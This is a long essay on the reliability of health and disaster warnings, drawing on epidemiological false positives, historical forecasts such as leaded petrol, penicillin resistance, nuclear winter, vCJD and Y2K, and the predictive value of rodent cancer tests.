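The patients in all of these reports were actually ill. When a warning based on measured harm fails, it is usually because something else caused the illness.

In 1981 Brian MacMahon and colleagues at Harvard compared 369 patients who had pancreatic cancer with 644 other hospital patients. People who drank three or more cups of coffee a day appeared to have 2.7 times the risk of those who drank none. However, many of the comparison patients were treated by the cancer patients' doctors, often for stomach or bowel complaints, which tend to make people cut down on coffee. This may have made the cancer patients' ordinary coffee drinking look heavy.

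Smoking was another difficulty, because it causes pancreatic cancer and smokers tend to drink more coffee. Coffee can therefore appear to cause cancers that are due to cigarettes, a problem epidemiologists call confounding. MacMahon's group adjusted for smoking, but the adjustment depended on accurate information about how much people smoked. *Coffee and pancreatic cancer risk among never‐smokers*, which used data from a large study of British women, avoided the problem by including only women who had never smoked, and found no significant association.

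IARC's *The role of epidemiology in cancer hazard identification* now lists the pancreas among the organs for which the evidence suggests that coffee does not cause cancer. *Coffee Consumption and Pancreatic Cancer Risk* compared seven reviews and found that they disagreed about whether coffee drinkers had more of the disease or less. Such mixed results are about what one would expect if coffee has little or no effect.

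The second famous failure had no comparison group. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and 12 co-authors described 12 children with bowel symptoms and developmental disorders, mostly autism. The parents of eight linked the start of the behavioural problems to the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. But children receive their first MMR dose early in their second year, around the age when parents often begin to notice autism.

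Suppose, to use invented but realistic numbers, that a country vaccinates 600,000 children a year and that one in 200 of them, or 3,000, has autism. If their parents first notice signs at some point in a two-year period that includes the vaccination, and every month is equally likely, the parents of 125 children will first notice signs within a month after the injection. Even if the vaccine were harmless, there would be many more than eight such stories every year by coincidence.

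The paper falsely presented its 12 children as consecutive referrals. The journalist Brian Deer showed that some had come through anti-vaccine campaigners and that the paper had misreported medical histories. *The Lancet* retracted it in 2010. A Danish study of 537,000 children had found in 2002 that autism was no more common among those who had received MMR. Meanwhile, vaccination among young children in England had fallen from about 92% to about 80%, and measles later returned.

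Chance produces false signals too, especially when researchers make many comparisons. By convention, they often call a result statistically significant if a harmless exposure would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Someone who tests one harmless drug against 20 unrelated illnesses therefore has a 64% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95²⁰). Online databases make it easy to run hundreds of comparisons and publish only the striking ones.

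People's memories can also bias a count. IARC (2024) found that many studies consistently showed more ovarian cancer among women who reported using body powder between their legs, but it could not rule out that the way women reported their use had distorted the results, or that asbestos in the talc explained the excess. It classed talc as "probably" carcinogenic, one step below the top category.

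### Can researchers be too suspicious of false positives?

Boffetta, McLaughlin and colleagues (2008), in *False-positive results in cancer epidemiology*, argued that false positives were a serious problem and called for more humility. They relied on examples, including coffee, and did not count how often false positives occurred. Blair, Saracci and colleagues (2009), in *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives*, replied that a few examples cannot show how common a problem is. They also pointed out that in the 1981 coffee paper, the researchers had asked for their result to be checked against other data and had not called for public action.

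The reply's best argument is that errors can also make a study understate real harm. Suppose 20% of workers are exposed to a hazard that raises their risk of lung cancer by 50%, and the records classify 80% of each group correctly. Out of 100 workers, the records will list 32 as exposed, of whom only 16 really were, so the average risk among the 32 is 1.25 times normal. The 68 listed as unexposed include four who were exposed, so their average risk is about 1.03 times normal. The study will find an increase of about 21% instead of 50%, and many readers will attribute the small difference to chance.

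According to HealthDay's *Higher education tied to lower cancer death rates*, the 2008 paper by Boffetta and colleagues listed acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics and synthetic fibres, as a likely false positive for lung cancer because the association had shrunk steadily in studies from 1980 to 1998. In 2024, however, IARC put acrylonitrile in its highest category, "carcinogenic to humans", because of lung cancer. The strongest evidence was a large study in which workers with higher exposure died of lung cancer at a higher rate, a result that held up under several checks for bias. Coffee is still a good example of a false positive, but the question of acrylonitrile had not been settled when the paper listed it.

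Demetriou, Straif and Vineis (2012), in *From testing to estimation*, reviewed 509 agents that IARC had called "not classifiable", meaning that the evidence did not allow a verdict, and found potentially false associations with cancer for 37 of them. They estimated the overall frequency of such findings at 3% to 10%, and concluded that false positives were not common in the field. The main causes were confounding and errors in measuring exposure.

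A figure of this kind estimates how often studies report alarming results for agents without an established cancer risk. A low figure does not mean that 90% or more of alarming results are true. That share, which a reader of an alarming study needs to know, also depends on how many of the suspected hazards were real.

### The formula for predictive value

The predictive value of a signal is the share of positive results that are true. It depends on the share of suspected hazards that are real (*p*), the chance that a study detects a real one, which statisticians call its power, and the chance that a harmless one gives a positive result anyway (*f*):

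predictive value = (*p* × power) ÷ (*p* × power + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose researchers study 1,000 suspected hazards, of which 10% are real. With 80% power, they detect 80 of the 100 real hazards. With a false positive rate of 5%, they also get 45 positive results from the 900 harmless ones. Of the 125 positive results, 80 (64%) are true and 45 (36%) are false. *Assessing the probability that a positive report is false* (Wacholder, Chanock and colleagues, 2004) uses the share of positive results that are false to explain why so many reported links between genes and cancer are false.

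The predictive value depends heavily on the share of suspected hazards that are real. If half are real, 94% of signals are true, and if only 1% are, just 14% are true. This is why a suspicion already supported by chemistry or animal tests deserves more trust than one from a blind search through a database. If Demetriou and colleagues' range of 3% to 10% is a fair guide to the false positive rate, the example's predictive value lies between 75% and 47%. The example assumes that 10% of suspected hazards are real, but nobody knows the true share.

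Repeating the studies helps if the errors are due to chance. A second independent study of each of the 125 signals would confirm 64 of the 80 true ones and about two of the 45 false ones, which would raise the predictive value to 97%. But one study or the other would miss 36 of the original 100 real hazards.

Repeating a study does not remove confounding, because the same confounder is usually present the next time. Suppose that 135 of the 900 harmless exposures are more common among smokers, and that smoking therefore produces a false signal in every study of them. The first round then yields 80 true signals and about 173 false ones, so 32% are true. After the second round, 64 true signals and about 137 false ones remain, and the share that are true is still 32%. To do better, researchers have to change the design, as the British coffee study did when it left out smokers, or find another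 kind of evidence, such as a reaction that returns when a person is exposed again.

### Rates for drugs and for cancer

Measured harm is strong evidence for a warning only once researchers have established its cause. The follow-up counts for drugs and cancer differ greatly depending on whether they had done so.

| Warnings followed up | Number | Supported | Contradicted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
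| Drug reports of 1963, convincing when published (Venning) | 28 | 28, on the original evidence | 0 | 0 |
| Drug reports of 1963, unconvincing when published (Venning) | 19 | 7 | 0 proven | 12 |
| Drug reports of 1997 (Loke and colleagues) | 63 | 3 | at most 8 | at least 52 |
| Database signals of 2017–21 (Loke and colleagues) | 56 | 0 | 1 | 55 |
| Agents that IARC had classed as carcinogenic and then re-evaluated (IARC) | more than 100 | all but one | 1 | 0 |

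For cancer, warnings backed by the strongest evidence have an excellent record. When IARC's expert groups reviewed the more than 100 agents then in its highest category, they downgraded only one, a type of human papillomavirus. About 99% of the classifications held up, although IARC was checking its own earlier verdicts. Experts had reached those verdicts after years of research, so the rate is weak evidence of how often a first alarming study proves right. Agents with weaker evidence in people have moved up IARC's scale more often than down, so "limited" evidence has been a better guide than the word suggests. However, IARC mostly picks agents that are already under suspicion, and its record may not apply to links found in searches that start without a suspect.

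The only usable rate for doubtful first reports about drugs comes from Venning, who found that 7 of 19 (37%) had proved right after 18 years. The rate could be higher, since the other 12 reports were never settled. The more recent surveys give no usable rate because hardly anyone followed up the signals. All of these figures come from fields where researchers can compare many patients or workers with similar people who were not exposed. The rates cannot be applied to a warning about a single, unprecedented event, which allows no such comparison.

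## How did well-known warnings made before the predicted harm turn out?

Warnings of famine, nuclear war and worldwide computer failure are too rare for anyone to calculate how often they prove right, but examining a single warning can still show which steps in its reasoning were correct. Seven of the best-known warnings show how extrapolation fails. They cannot be used to estimate a success rate, because a warning usually becomes famous by coming true or by failing badly.

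### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to add a lead compound, tetraethyl lead, to petrol to stop engines "knocking", which happens when the fuel ignites too early. Doctors had long known that lead damages the nerves. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that in 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang over busy streets. Thomas Midgley, the company's chief chemist, replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, but admitted that nobody had done any experiments.

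The first measured harm was in factory workers. Because they were a heavily exposed group, this was grade 4 evidence. In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within days of one another, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. At least six more had died at two other sites. At one of those, where workers often hallucinated insects, The New York Times found more than 300 cases of lead poisoning.

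Critics of leaded petrol extrapolated from the harm to workers to a danger for the public. They argued that the compound poisons people at high doses, that lead builds up in the body so small daily amounts can eventually do what a large dose does quickly, and that cars would spread lead along every street in the country. At a conference in May 1925, the industry answered that the dead workers had been careless and that exposure in the street was different from exposure in a factory. Emery Hayhurst, a state health official who was also a paid consultant to the additive's manufacturer, pointed out that 27 months of sales had produced no known poisonings among the public. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, expected the poisoning to develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. Nobody at the conference seems to have forecast how many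 people would be poisoned.

A government committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might reveal chronic disease. The Public Health Service never did the long-term research that the committee asked for, and for 40 years the industry paid for all studies of the additive. The industry's leading expert, Robert Kehoe, found lead even in farmers in a remote Mexican village and concluded that some lead in the body was natural. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists showed that people carried hundreds of times more lead than people had before the industrial revolution.

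Henderson was right about the spread of leaded petrol, which made up 90% of American petrol between 1930 and 1976 (Kovarik, 2005, *ETHYL*). Henderson was also right about the exposure. *Lead in petrol* (1990), a review of the health evidence, reports that average blood lead in the United States fell from 1976 in close step with the amount of lead in petrol. Researchers have since linked blood lead of 5 micrograms per decilitre or less to damage to children's brains, and have found no safe threshold. A journalist in The Nation (2000) estimated that about 68 million young American children had toxic exposures from petrol between 1927 and 1987, though the figure depends on the level of exposure counted as toxic.

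Low doses did prove harmful, as the extrapolation from high doses had predicted, but the harm took a different form. The workers hallucinated and died, while the children lost some intelligence and attention. No parent or doctor could have traced that loss to petrol without testing many children, so Hayhurst's 27 months without a reported poisoning were very weak evidence of safety. Haven Emerson, a professor of public health, had warned the 1925 conference that counting deaths would miss disabilities in survivors.

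### Penicillin resistance

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, ended his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945), by warning that it was easy to make microbes resistant in the laboratory by exposing them to doses too small to kill them, and that the same had occasionally happened in patients. Other scientists had already found an enzyme that destroys penicillin by 1940 and a resistant hospital infection in 1942, according to *Penicillin binding protein 4*. The warning thus rested on laboratory demonstrations and a few precursors (grades 2 and 3).

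Fleming expected that people would one day buy penicillin in shops and take too little of it, and that the surviving microbes would become resistant and infect someone else. In his example, Mr X treats his sore throat with a small dose and passes the resistant bacteria to his wife, who dies of pneumonia because penicillin no longer works. Fleming gave no dates or numbers.

Resistance came quickly. At Hammersmith Hospital in London, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found that the resistant share of staphylococci, a common cause of wound infections, rose from 12.5% to 38% between April 1946 and June 1947. *The Silent Pandemic* reports that it was 59% by 1948. Chambers (2001), in *The changing epidemiology of Staphylococcus aureus?*, describes a Danish study of more than 2,000 blood samples from 1957 to 1966, in which 85–90% of hospital strains and 65–70% of strains from outside hospitals were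 resistant.

Fleming was right that exposure to penicillin would produce resistance and that resistance would spread, but mostly wrong about how this would happen. Resistance became common in hospitals, where doctors controlled the doses, at least a decade before it did outside them. Barber found that a minority of resistant strains was spreading from patient to patient, partly through the nursing staff. The gene for the enzyme that destroys penicillin can also pass from one bacterium to another. Fleming advised patients to "use enough", but Chambers argues that exposure to antibiotics inevitably produces resistance, so the remedy is to use less of them overall.

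Fleming's warning would look like a false alarm if it were judged only by his own example, the Mr X story, which has not come true. Group A streptococcus is the usual bacterial cause of a sore throat, and *A review of penicillin binding protein and group A Streptococcus* found no record of a naturally penicillin-resistant strain. However, Kalladeen, Cheddie and Akpaka (2024), in *Group A streptococcus isolated in Guyana with reduced susceptibility to β-lactam antibiotics*, mention several reports of strains on which penicillin and related drugs work less well.

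Later forecasters estimated deaths from resistance, and their estimates vary widely. A British government review projected that resistance to all antimicrobial drugs could kill 10 million people a year by 2050. Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, forecast 1.91 million deaths in 2050, up from 1.14 million in 2021. Those figures include only deaths that would not have happened if the bacteria had been treatable. Their 2050 forecast for everyone who dies with a resistant infection is 8.22 million. Much of the difference between the estimates may therefore come from different ways of counting deaths.

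### The famine forecast of 1968

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes governments began. Later editions extended the period to include the 1980s. In 1968 the world's population was about 3.5 billion and growing by about 2% a year, fast enough to double in 35 years. India had just had two severe droughts and was relying on American grain. Ehrlich extrapolated the population growth and assumed that food production could not keep up.

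Ehrlich's population projection was good. Growth of 2% a year from 3.5 billion gives 5.4 billion after 22 years (3.5 × 1.02²²), and the actual population in 1990 was about 5.3 billion. His assumption about food was wrong. New short-stemmed wheat varieties, which can carry heavy heads of grain without falling over, helped raise India's wheat harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Famines killed several million people in the 1970s and 1980s, notably in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia, and war or political upheaval played a large part in most of them. That is a few per cent of 200 million, the lowest reading of the "hundreds of millions" of deaths he predicted. Ehrlich also expected the world's death rate to rise, but it fell from roughly 13 per 1,000 people a year in the late 1960s to about 10 in the late 1980s.

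The famine forecast in *The Population Bomb* was a false alarm for the decades it named. The plant breeders' seeds that arguably averted the famine were already growing in Indian fields when the book came out, so the evidence against the forecast existed at the time. Ehrlich had also said that no crash programme could prevent the famines, which makes it hard to defend the forecast by crediting such a programme afterwards. In 2009 Paul and Anne Ehrlich wrote that the book had been too optimistic about the future, but that is a separate, longer-term claim about the environment and doesn't make the original dates correct.

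### The Kuwait oil fires

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells. In January, before most of the fires began, some scientists had warned that the smoke could change the weather far beyond Kuwait. The astronomer Carl Sagan said it might disrupt farming across much of South Asia, and compared the likely effect to that of the 1815 Tambora eruption. That eruption cooled the northern hemisphere by roughly half a degree on average and caused a "year without a summer" in parts of it.

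The argument had four steps:

1. Burning wells produce a huge quantity of black smoke.
2. Sunlight heats the smoke, which makes it rise.
3. Once above the rain clouds, the smoke stays up for months and spreads over other countries.
4. The ground beneath it cools.

Physicists understood each process, but nobody had seen an oil fire cool a region, so the evidence was grade 1. Not everyone accepted the forecast. While the wells were still burning, modellers at Britain's Meteorological Office published a prediction of severe effects near Kuwait but little change in the global climate.

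Researchers then flew through the smoke and measured it. The atmospheric scientists Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke reported in *Science* in 1992 that the fires emitted fewer particles than expected, and that the smoke was less black, stayed low in the atmosphere and did not last long. Step 1 was partly wrong, and step 2 was so wrong that step 3 never happened. Step 4 was right where the smoke was thick. Sagan later wrote that temperatures over the Persian Gulf had dropped by 4–6°C, but that Asia was spared. The warning of cooling across a much wider region was a false alarm.

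### Nuclear winter

Sagan's argument about smoke came from his earlier work on nuclear war. In 1983 he, the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco and three colleagues calculated that a war with several thousand megatons of explosives would set cities on fire and fill the upper atmosphere with soot. Temperatures inland could drop to between −15°C and −25°C. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the heat stored in the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, which people came to call "nuclear autumn".

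Later models restored some of the predicted severity. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues assumed that a war between the United States and Russia would put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and found an average global cooling of 7–8°C that lasted for years. The dispute is now over how much soot would get there. For a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, Robock's group assumed 5 million tonnes and found a cooling of about 1.25°C. In 2018 scientists at the Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires themselves and concluded that most of the soot would stay too low to affect the climate much. Robock and colleagues replied that the Los Alamos scientists had assumed too little fuel on the ground for a firestorm.

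The Kuwait fires are weak evidence here because scattered wells in a desert burn differently from a city. They showed only that smoke does not always lift itself into the stratosphere. In 2017, forest fires in British Columbia sent about 300,000 tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, and sunlight then heated the smoke and made it rise from about 12 km to 23 km within two months. The American–Russian scenario, however, involves 500 times that amount of soot.

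*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a US National Academies report requested by Congress, examined each stage from weapons and fires through smoke and climate to crops and societies. It found important uncertainties at every stage and did not settle which side was right. It called for systematic comparisons between models.

Uncertainties in such a chain multiply. The amount of soot in the stratosphere depends on the area burned, the fuel per hectare, the share of the fuel that burns, the share of the burned fuel that becomes soot, and the share of the soot that rises high enough. If each of these could be half or double the best estimate, the result could be 32 times too high or too low (2⁵). All five errors are very unlikely to go in the same direction, but an error of five or ten times would be unsurprising. The direction of the effect is much more certain, because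 soot in the stratosphere blocks sunlight and cools the ground below. Nuclear winter remains undecided because the dispute is about the size of the effect, which determines whether a war would cause a few poor harvests or a worldwide famine.

### The human form of mad cow disease

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread through British cattle in the 1980s, probably because farmers gave them feed containing the remains of other cattle. *Variant CJD* (Ritchie, Peden and Barria, 2021) puts the peak at more than 37,000 cases in 1992. Cats and zoo antelopes developed similar diseases, which suggested that the infection could cross between species. For years the British government told people that beef was probably safe. In March 1996 doctors described ten unusually young patients with a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare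 and fatal human brain disease, and suspected that BSE was the cause. Mice infected with tissue from patients developed the same distinctive pattern of disease as mice infected with tissue from cattle, which confirmed the extrapolation from cattle to people.

Forecasting the number of deaths was much harder. In August 2000 a team at Oxford led by Roy Anderson estimated that between 63 and 136,000 people in Britain would die of variant CJD. Britain had recorded 79 cases by then, and the team calculated that 750,000 infected cattle had entered the food chain, according to The Independent. HUM-MOLGEN's *A Modelling Study on Variant Creutzfeld-Jacob Disease Mortality* (2000) reports that the team tested more than five million combinations of assumptions, and the range covers those that fitted the deaths so far. Anderson told Prospect that the team did not know how infectious the beef was or how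 long the disease took to appear. He thought that in a normal world they would not have published.

*Bovine spongiform encephalopathy and variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease* (Brown et al., 2001) links the likely size of the human outbreak to the delay between infection and illness. If variant CJD took 5–10 years to appear, the first patients had caught it in the mid- to late 1980s, when exposure was at its worst, and the outbreak would probably stay small. If it took 10–15 years, they had caught it in the early 1980s, when few cattle had BSE, and the people infected during the much heavier exposure later in the decade had not yet fallen ill.

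Britain had 178 cases of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which was within the published range, but the top of that range was more than 700 times too high. *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) estimates an average delay of about 12 years, which fits the more alarming of the two possibilities. The outbreak still stayed small, probably because BSE passes from cattle to people with great difficulty. Controls on feed and meat from 1988 onwards must have prevented some infections, but they cannot explain the gap, since the forecast already accounted for the cattle that people had eaten.

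The upper limit came down as doctors kept counting. Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, in *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK*, describe how it changed with each year of data:

| Data up to the end of | Upper limit for future cases |
|---|---|
| 2000 | about 50,000 |
| 2001 | about 7,000 |
| 2002 | 540 |

The forecasters attribute the latest reductions in their estimates entirely to the falling number of cases and the stable ages of the patients, not to a better understanding of the disease. Their best estimate in 2003 was 40 more cases. There had been 121 deaths by then, and the final total implies about 57 more, so the forecast was fairly accurate.

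Extra evidence did not always improve the forecasts. A survey of 8,318 stored appendixes found one with signs of infection, and including this result raised Ghani and colleagues' upper limit from 540 to 2,600. In 2010 another model gave a middle estimate of 390 future cases, but fewer than ten have followed. Later surveys found abnormal protein in one in 2,000 to 4,000 appendixes, far more than the number of patients would suggest, and nobody has fully explained the discrepancy. Almost all the patients shared a version of one gene that about 40% of people of European ancestry carry. People with other versions may take longer to fall ill, but Britain has had no case since 2016, and Roberts and colleagues estimate a 48% chance that there will never be another.

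### The Year 2000 fault

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. In 2000, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65. Small failures appeared before 2000. In 1992 a school in Minnesota invited a 104-year-old woman to join its kindergarten because its records showed that she was born in "88", and some shops' machines later refused credit cards with expiry dates in 2000. Engineers could also reproduce the fault by setting a computer's clock forward, so the evidence included laboratory demonstrations as well as precursors.

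Forecasters extrapolated from these failures to thousands of simultaneous ones that would spread through power grids, banks and supply chains. Edward Yardeni, a prominent Wall Street economist, put the chance of a severe worldwide recession at 70%. Governments and companies spent a commonly estimated $100 billion or so on repairs in the United States and $300 billion or more worldwide.

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The United States temporarily could not process images from some spy satellites. The worst known harm was probably in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women falsely low estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

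The places that had spent little offer a partial test of whether the repairs had prevented a disaster. Italy, Russia and South Korea had prepared much less thoroughly than the United States or Britain, and many small businesses everywhere had done almost nothing, yet they also avoided serious disruption. The economist John Quiggin argued from such comparisons that much of the spending had been unnecessary, and that waiting to fix whatever broke would often have been cheaper.

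The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because countries that started late could install corrected software that others had already paid for, and some of them depended less on computers. But if the fault could have brought down national power grids, at least one poorly prepared country should have had a long blackout. The repairs probably averted many ordinary failures, such as wrong bills and lost records, though nobody can say how many. The collapse some people feared was probably never a serious possibility.

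### Which kinds of extrapolation did better?

| Warning | Evidence at the time | Kind of extrapolation | Outcome | What held or failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, 1922–25 | Grade 4 | High dose to low, workers to public | Vindicated | Held, but the harm was subtler |
| Penicillin resistance, 1945 | Grades 2–3 | Small event to large | Vindicated | Held, but mostly by another route |
| Famine, 1968 | Rising population, recent droughts | Trend | False alarm | Population held, food assumption failed |
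| Nuclear winter, 1983 | Grade 1 | Untried mechanism | Undecided | Amount of soot disputed |
| Kuwait oil fires, 1991 | Grade 1 | Untried mechanism | False alarm outside the Gulf | Smoke did not rise high enough |
| Mad cow disease in people, 1980s–2000 | Grade 3, later early human cases | Cattle to people, then first cases to total | Right in kind, far off in size | Infection of people held, upper limit failed |
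| Year 2000 fault, 1990s | Grades 2–3 | Small event to large | Averted or never serious | Fault was real, chain reaction did not appear |

Warnings that extended a measured effect to new people or new doses did best. They were right about leaded petrol, and right that BSE could infect people. But such warnings are not always reliable. Saccharin caused bladder tumours in rats through a process that does not seem to operate in people. Even a warning that is right about the hazard, as with BSE, may give very little indication of how many people will be hurt.

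Extrapolating from small events to large ones correctly predicted the outcome for penicillin resistance but not for the Year 2000 fault. A likely reason is that resistant bacteria multiply and spread by themselves, while a faulty program in one office usually doesn't spread to others. But even something that multiplies may not spread widely. The swine flu that alarmed American officials in 1976 barely spread beyond one army base.

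Ehrlich's famine forecast is a single case, so it is weak evidence about extrapolating trends in general. The population trend he extended was accurate, but he wrongly assumed that food production could not keep up.

Of the seven warnings, those based on untried mechanisms have the worst record, with one false alarm and one undecided case, though the CFC warning was also of this kind and proved right. Chemists had measured many of the reactions behind the CFC warning in laboratories. In the false alarm, nobody had measured how high the smoke from hundreds of burning oil wells would rise. A warning's reliability may depend more on how many of its steps have been measured than on the kind of extrapolation it uses.

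The warnings were right more often about the direction of harm than about its size. As predicted, leaded petrol poisoned the public, bacteria became resistant, people caught a fatal disease from beef, and some computers failed. Only the famine forecast was plainly wrong about direction, since death rates fell. The Kuwait forecast was right about the area under the smoke but wrong about areas beyond it. On size, Ehrlich was wrong by a factor of at least about 40, and the Oxford team's range for deaths from BSE contained the outcome but ran from 63 to 136,000. This comparison somewhat favours direction, because there are only two directions to choose from. Henderson and Fleming also gave no numbers, so they could not be wrong about size.

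Most of the errors in size among these seven cases were overestimates, but that may only reflect which cases people remember. The forecasts of ozone loss underestimated the loss over Antarctica. A bad estimate can be corrected quickly, as when two more years of counting cut the upper limit of the BSE forecasts from about 50,000 to 540. Such correction is possible when harm arrives gradually and somebody is recording it. It could not work for nuclear winter, because the first observation would come after the war.

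## How well do animal tests predict cancer in people?

Seven famous warnings are too few to estimate a success rate for extrapolation. Cancer tests on rats and mice come closer to providing one, because researchers have repeated the same kind of extrapolation on more than a thousand chemicals and can check some of the results against what happened to people. A tumour in a rat is grade 2 evidence because it demonstrates harm in the laboratory, in a stand-in for people.

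### How a two-year test works

Researchers usually give the chemical to rats and mice for two years, starting several weeks after birth, according to Huff, Jacobson and Davis (2008) in *The Limits of Two-Year Bioassay Exposure Regimens for Identifying Chemical Carcinogens*. A typical test has about 50 males and 50 females of each species at each dose, and an untreated group of the same size. Pathologists then examine the animals' organs under a microscope and compare the number of tumours in each group.

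The highest dose is the maximum tolerated dose, roughly the most that the animals can take every day without serious poisoning. Doses have to be high because the groups are small. If none of 50 unexposed animals has a particular tumour, about five of the 50 exposed animals must have it for the difference to be statistically significant, so the test can hardly detect a risk below 10%. A chemical that gave cancer to one person in 1,000 would harm 340,000 people in a country the size of the United States, but the same risk would cause an average of only 0.05 extra tumours in a group of 50 rats. A positive result therefore has to be extrapolated twice, from rodents to people and from a very high dose to a low one.

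### How IARC combines the evidence

IARC asks its expert groups to weigh studies of people, studies of animals, and evidence about mechanism, such as whether a chemical damages DNA. The July 2026 version of IARC's database sorts 1,060 agents into four groups:

| Group | Meaning | Agents | Evidence that usually leads there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | 135 | Sufficient evidence in people, or sufficient evidence in animals plus strong evidence of the mechanism in exposed people |
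| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | 98 | Two of these: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, strong evidence of a mechanism |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | 329 | One of those three |
| 3 | Not classifiable | 498 | Anything weaker, or animal tumours from a mechanism that does not operate in people |

*Establishing environmental causes of childhood cancer* explains that evidence in people is "sufficient" when researchers can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence, and "limited" when a link is credible but they cannot rule those out. Evidence in animals is usually "sufficient" if malignant tumours increased in two species or in two independent studies.

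IARC normally puts a chemical in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic," when the only evidence that it causes cancer is a positive rodent test. Group 3, the largest, is for substances IARC cannot classify, so a substance in it is not necessarily safe. After revising its rules in 2019, IARC moved caprolactam, a raw material for nylon, into Group 3. Caprolactam had been the only substance IARC classed as probably not carcinogenic.

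### Animal tests miss few known human carcinogens

Wilbourn, Haroun and colleagues (1986), in *Response of experimental animals to human carcinogens*, checked 44 chemicals and mixtures for which there was sufficient or limited evidence of cancer in people. Of these, 37 (84%) had also shown signs of causing cancer in animals. Nobody had adequately tested the other seven in animals.

A larger comparison by IARC and outside scientists found even closer agreement between animals and people. In *Concordance between sites of tumor development in humans and in experimental animals*, Krewski, Rice and colleagues started with 111 agents in Group 1 and set aside 20 that lacked suitable animal data, including some occupations, which animal tests can't reproduce. The other 91 all had evidence of causing cancer in animals, though it was limited for nine of them. If animal tests missed 5% of human carcinogens,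 the chance of seeing no misses among 91 would be less than 1%.

This result is partly circular. IARC had put nine of the 111 agents in Group 1 without sufficient evidence in people, and animal tests had helped to put most of them there. But without those, more than 80 agents remain, all positive.

A bigger problem is that scientists test known human carcinogens unusually thoroughly. In 1980, Carter's *Experimental tumours and their counterparts in man* named arsenic and benzene as the best-known chemicals that had caused cancer in people but not in animals. By 1986, Wilbourn and colleagues could cite new experiments in which benzene caused tumours in rats and mice, and an arsenic compound caused some in hamsters. When researchers know that a chemical causes cancer in people, they have a reason to keep testing it in animals after a negative result, but they may test an unfamiliar chemical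 only once. The perfect score therefore reflects what animal testing can eventually find, and a single routine test probably misses more.

Huff and colleagues argue that routine tests also end too early. They propose starting exposure in the womb and continuing it for 30 months or until the animals die naturally. A two-year-old rat is roughly comparable to a person in their sixties, and many human cancers appear after that age.

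Animal tests are less reliable for predicting where a cancer will appear. Krewski and colleagues could compare the affected organs for 60 agents, and 52 of them (87%) caused tumours in at least one of the same organ systems in people and animals. However, one shared organ system counts as a match even if the agent's other tumours appear in different places. Fourteen of the 60 agents caused liver tumours in animals, but only four of those were established causes of liver cancer in people.

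Animal tests are most useful as warnings if they come before the human cases. *Chemicals and cancer in humans* (Huff, 1993) found that animal evidence came first for nearly 30 agents, including DES and vinyl chloride, out of nearly 100 known or strongly suspected human carcinogens. For most of the 100, the human evidence came first, partly because some of those hazards were known before modern animal testing existed.

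### Half of all tested chemicals cause tumours

The main objection to rodent tests is that so many chemicals test positive. Ames and Gold (1997), in *Environmental Pollution, Pesticides, and the Prevention of Cancer*, counted 1,275 chemicals tested in rats, mice or both, of which 668 (52%) had caused cancer. Among chemicals tested in both species, the share was 57% for natural and 59% for synthetic ones.

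Many of the natural chemicals that test positive in animals are in ordinary food. Plants make pesticides against insects and fungi, and 35 of the 63 that researchers had tested were positive. So were 19 of the 28 chemicals tested from roasted coffee, which contains more than a thousand. Yet in 2016 IARC moved coffee from Group 2B to Group 3, after finding no convincing evidence that it causes any kind of cancer.

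Ames and Gold think that the high doses themselves explain many of the positive results:

1. A near-toxic dose, given every day, injures tissue and kills cells.
2. Neighbouring cells divide to replace them.
3. Each division is another opportunity for a mutation, so more divisions mean more cancer.
4. At the doses people usually receive, the tissue is not injured and the extra divisions do not happen.

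If this is right, a straight line from the high dose down to zero will overstate the danger of many chemicals. Regulators used such a line to calculate a "virtually safe dose", at which the lifetime risk of cancer would be at most one in a million. Ames and Gold report that for 96% of the carcinogens in US government tests, this dose was within a factor of ten of the maximum tolerated dose divided by 740,000. Regulators could therefore have made a similar estimate for most of these chemicals from the maximum tolerated dose, without counting any tumours.

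Ames and Gold doubt that scientists' choice of suspicious chemicals to test explains the high rate of positive results. They point out that 49% of the drugs with published cancer tests were positive too, even though drug companies try to avoid likely carcinogens. They add that experts who tried in 1990 to predict the results of upcoming tests disagreed widely, which suggests that nobody was very good at identifying likely carcinogens. And 55% of tested chemicals do not cause mutations, although those that do are more likely to be positive (79%, against 49% of those that don't).

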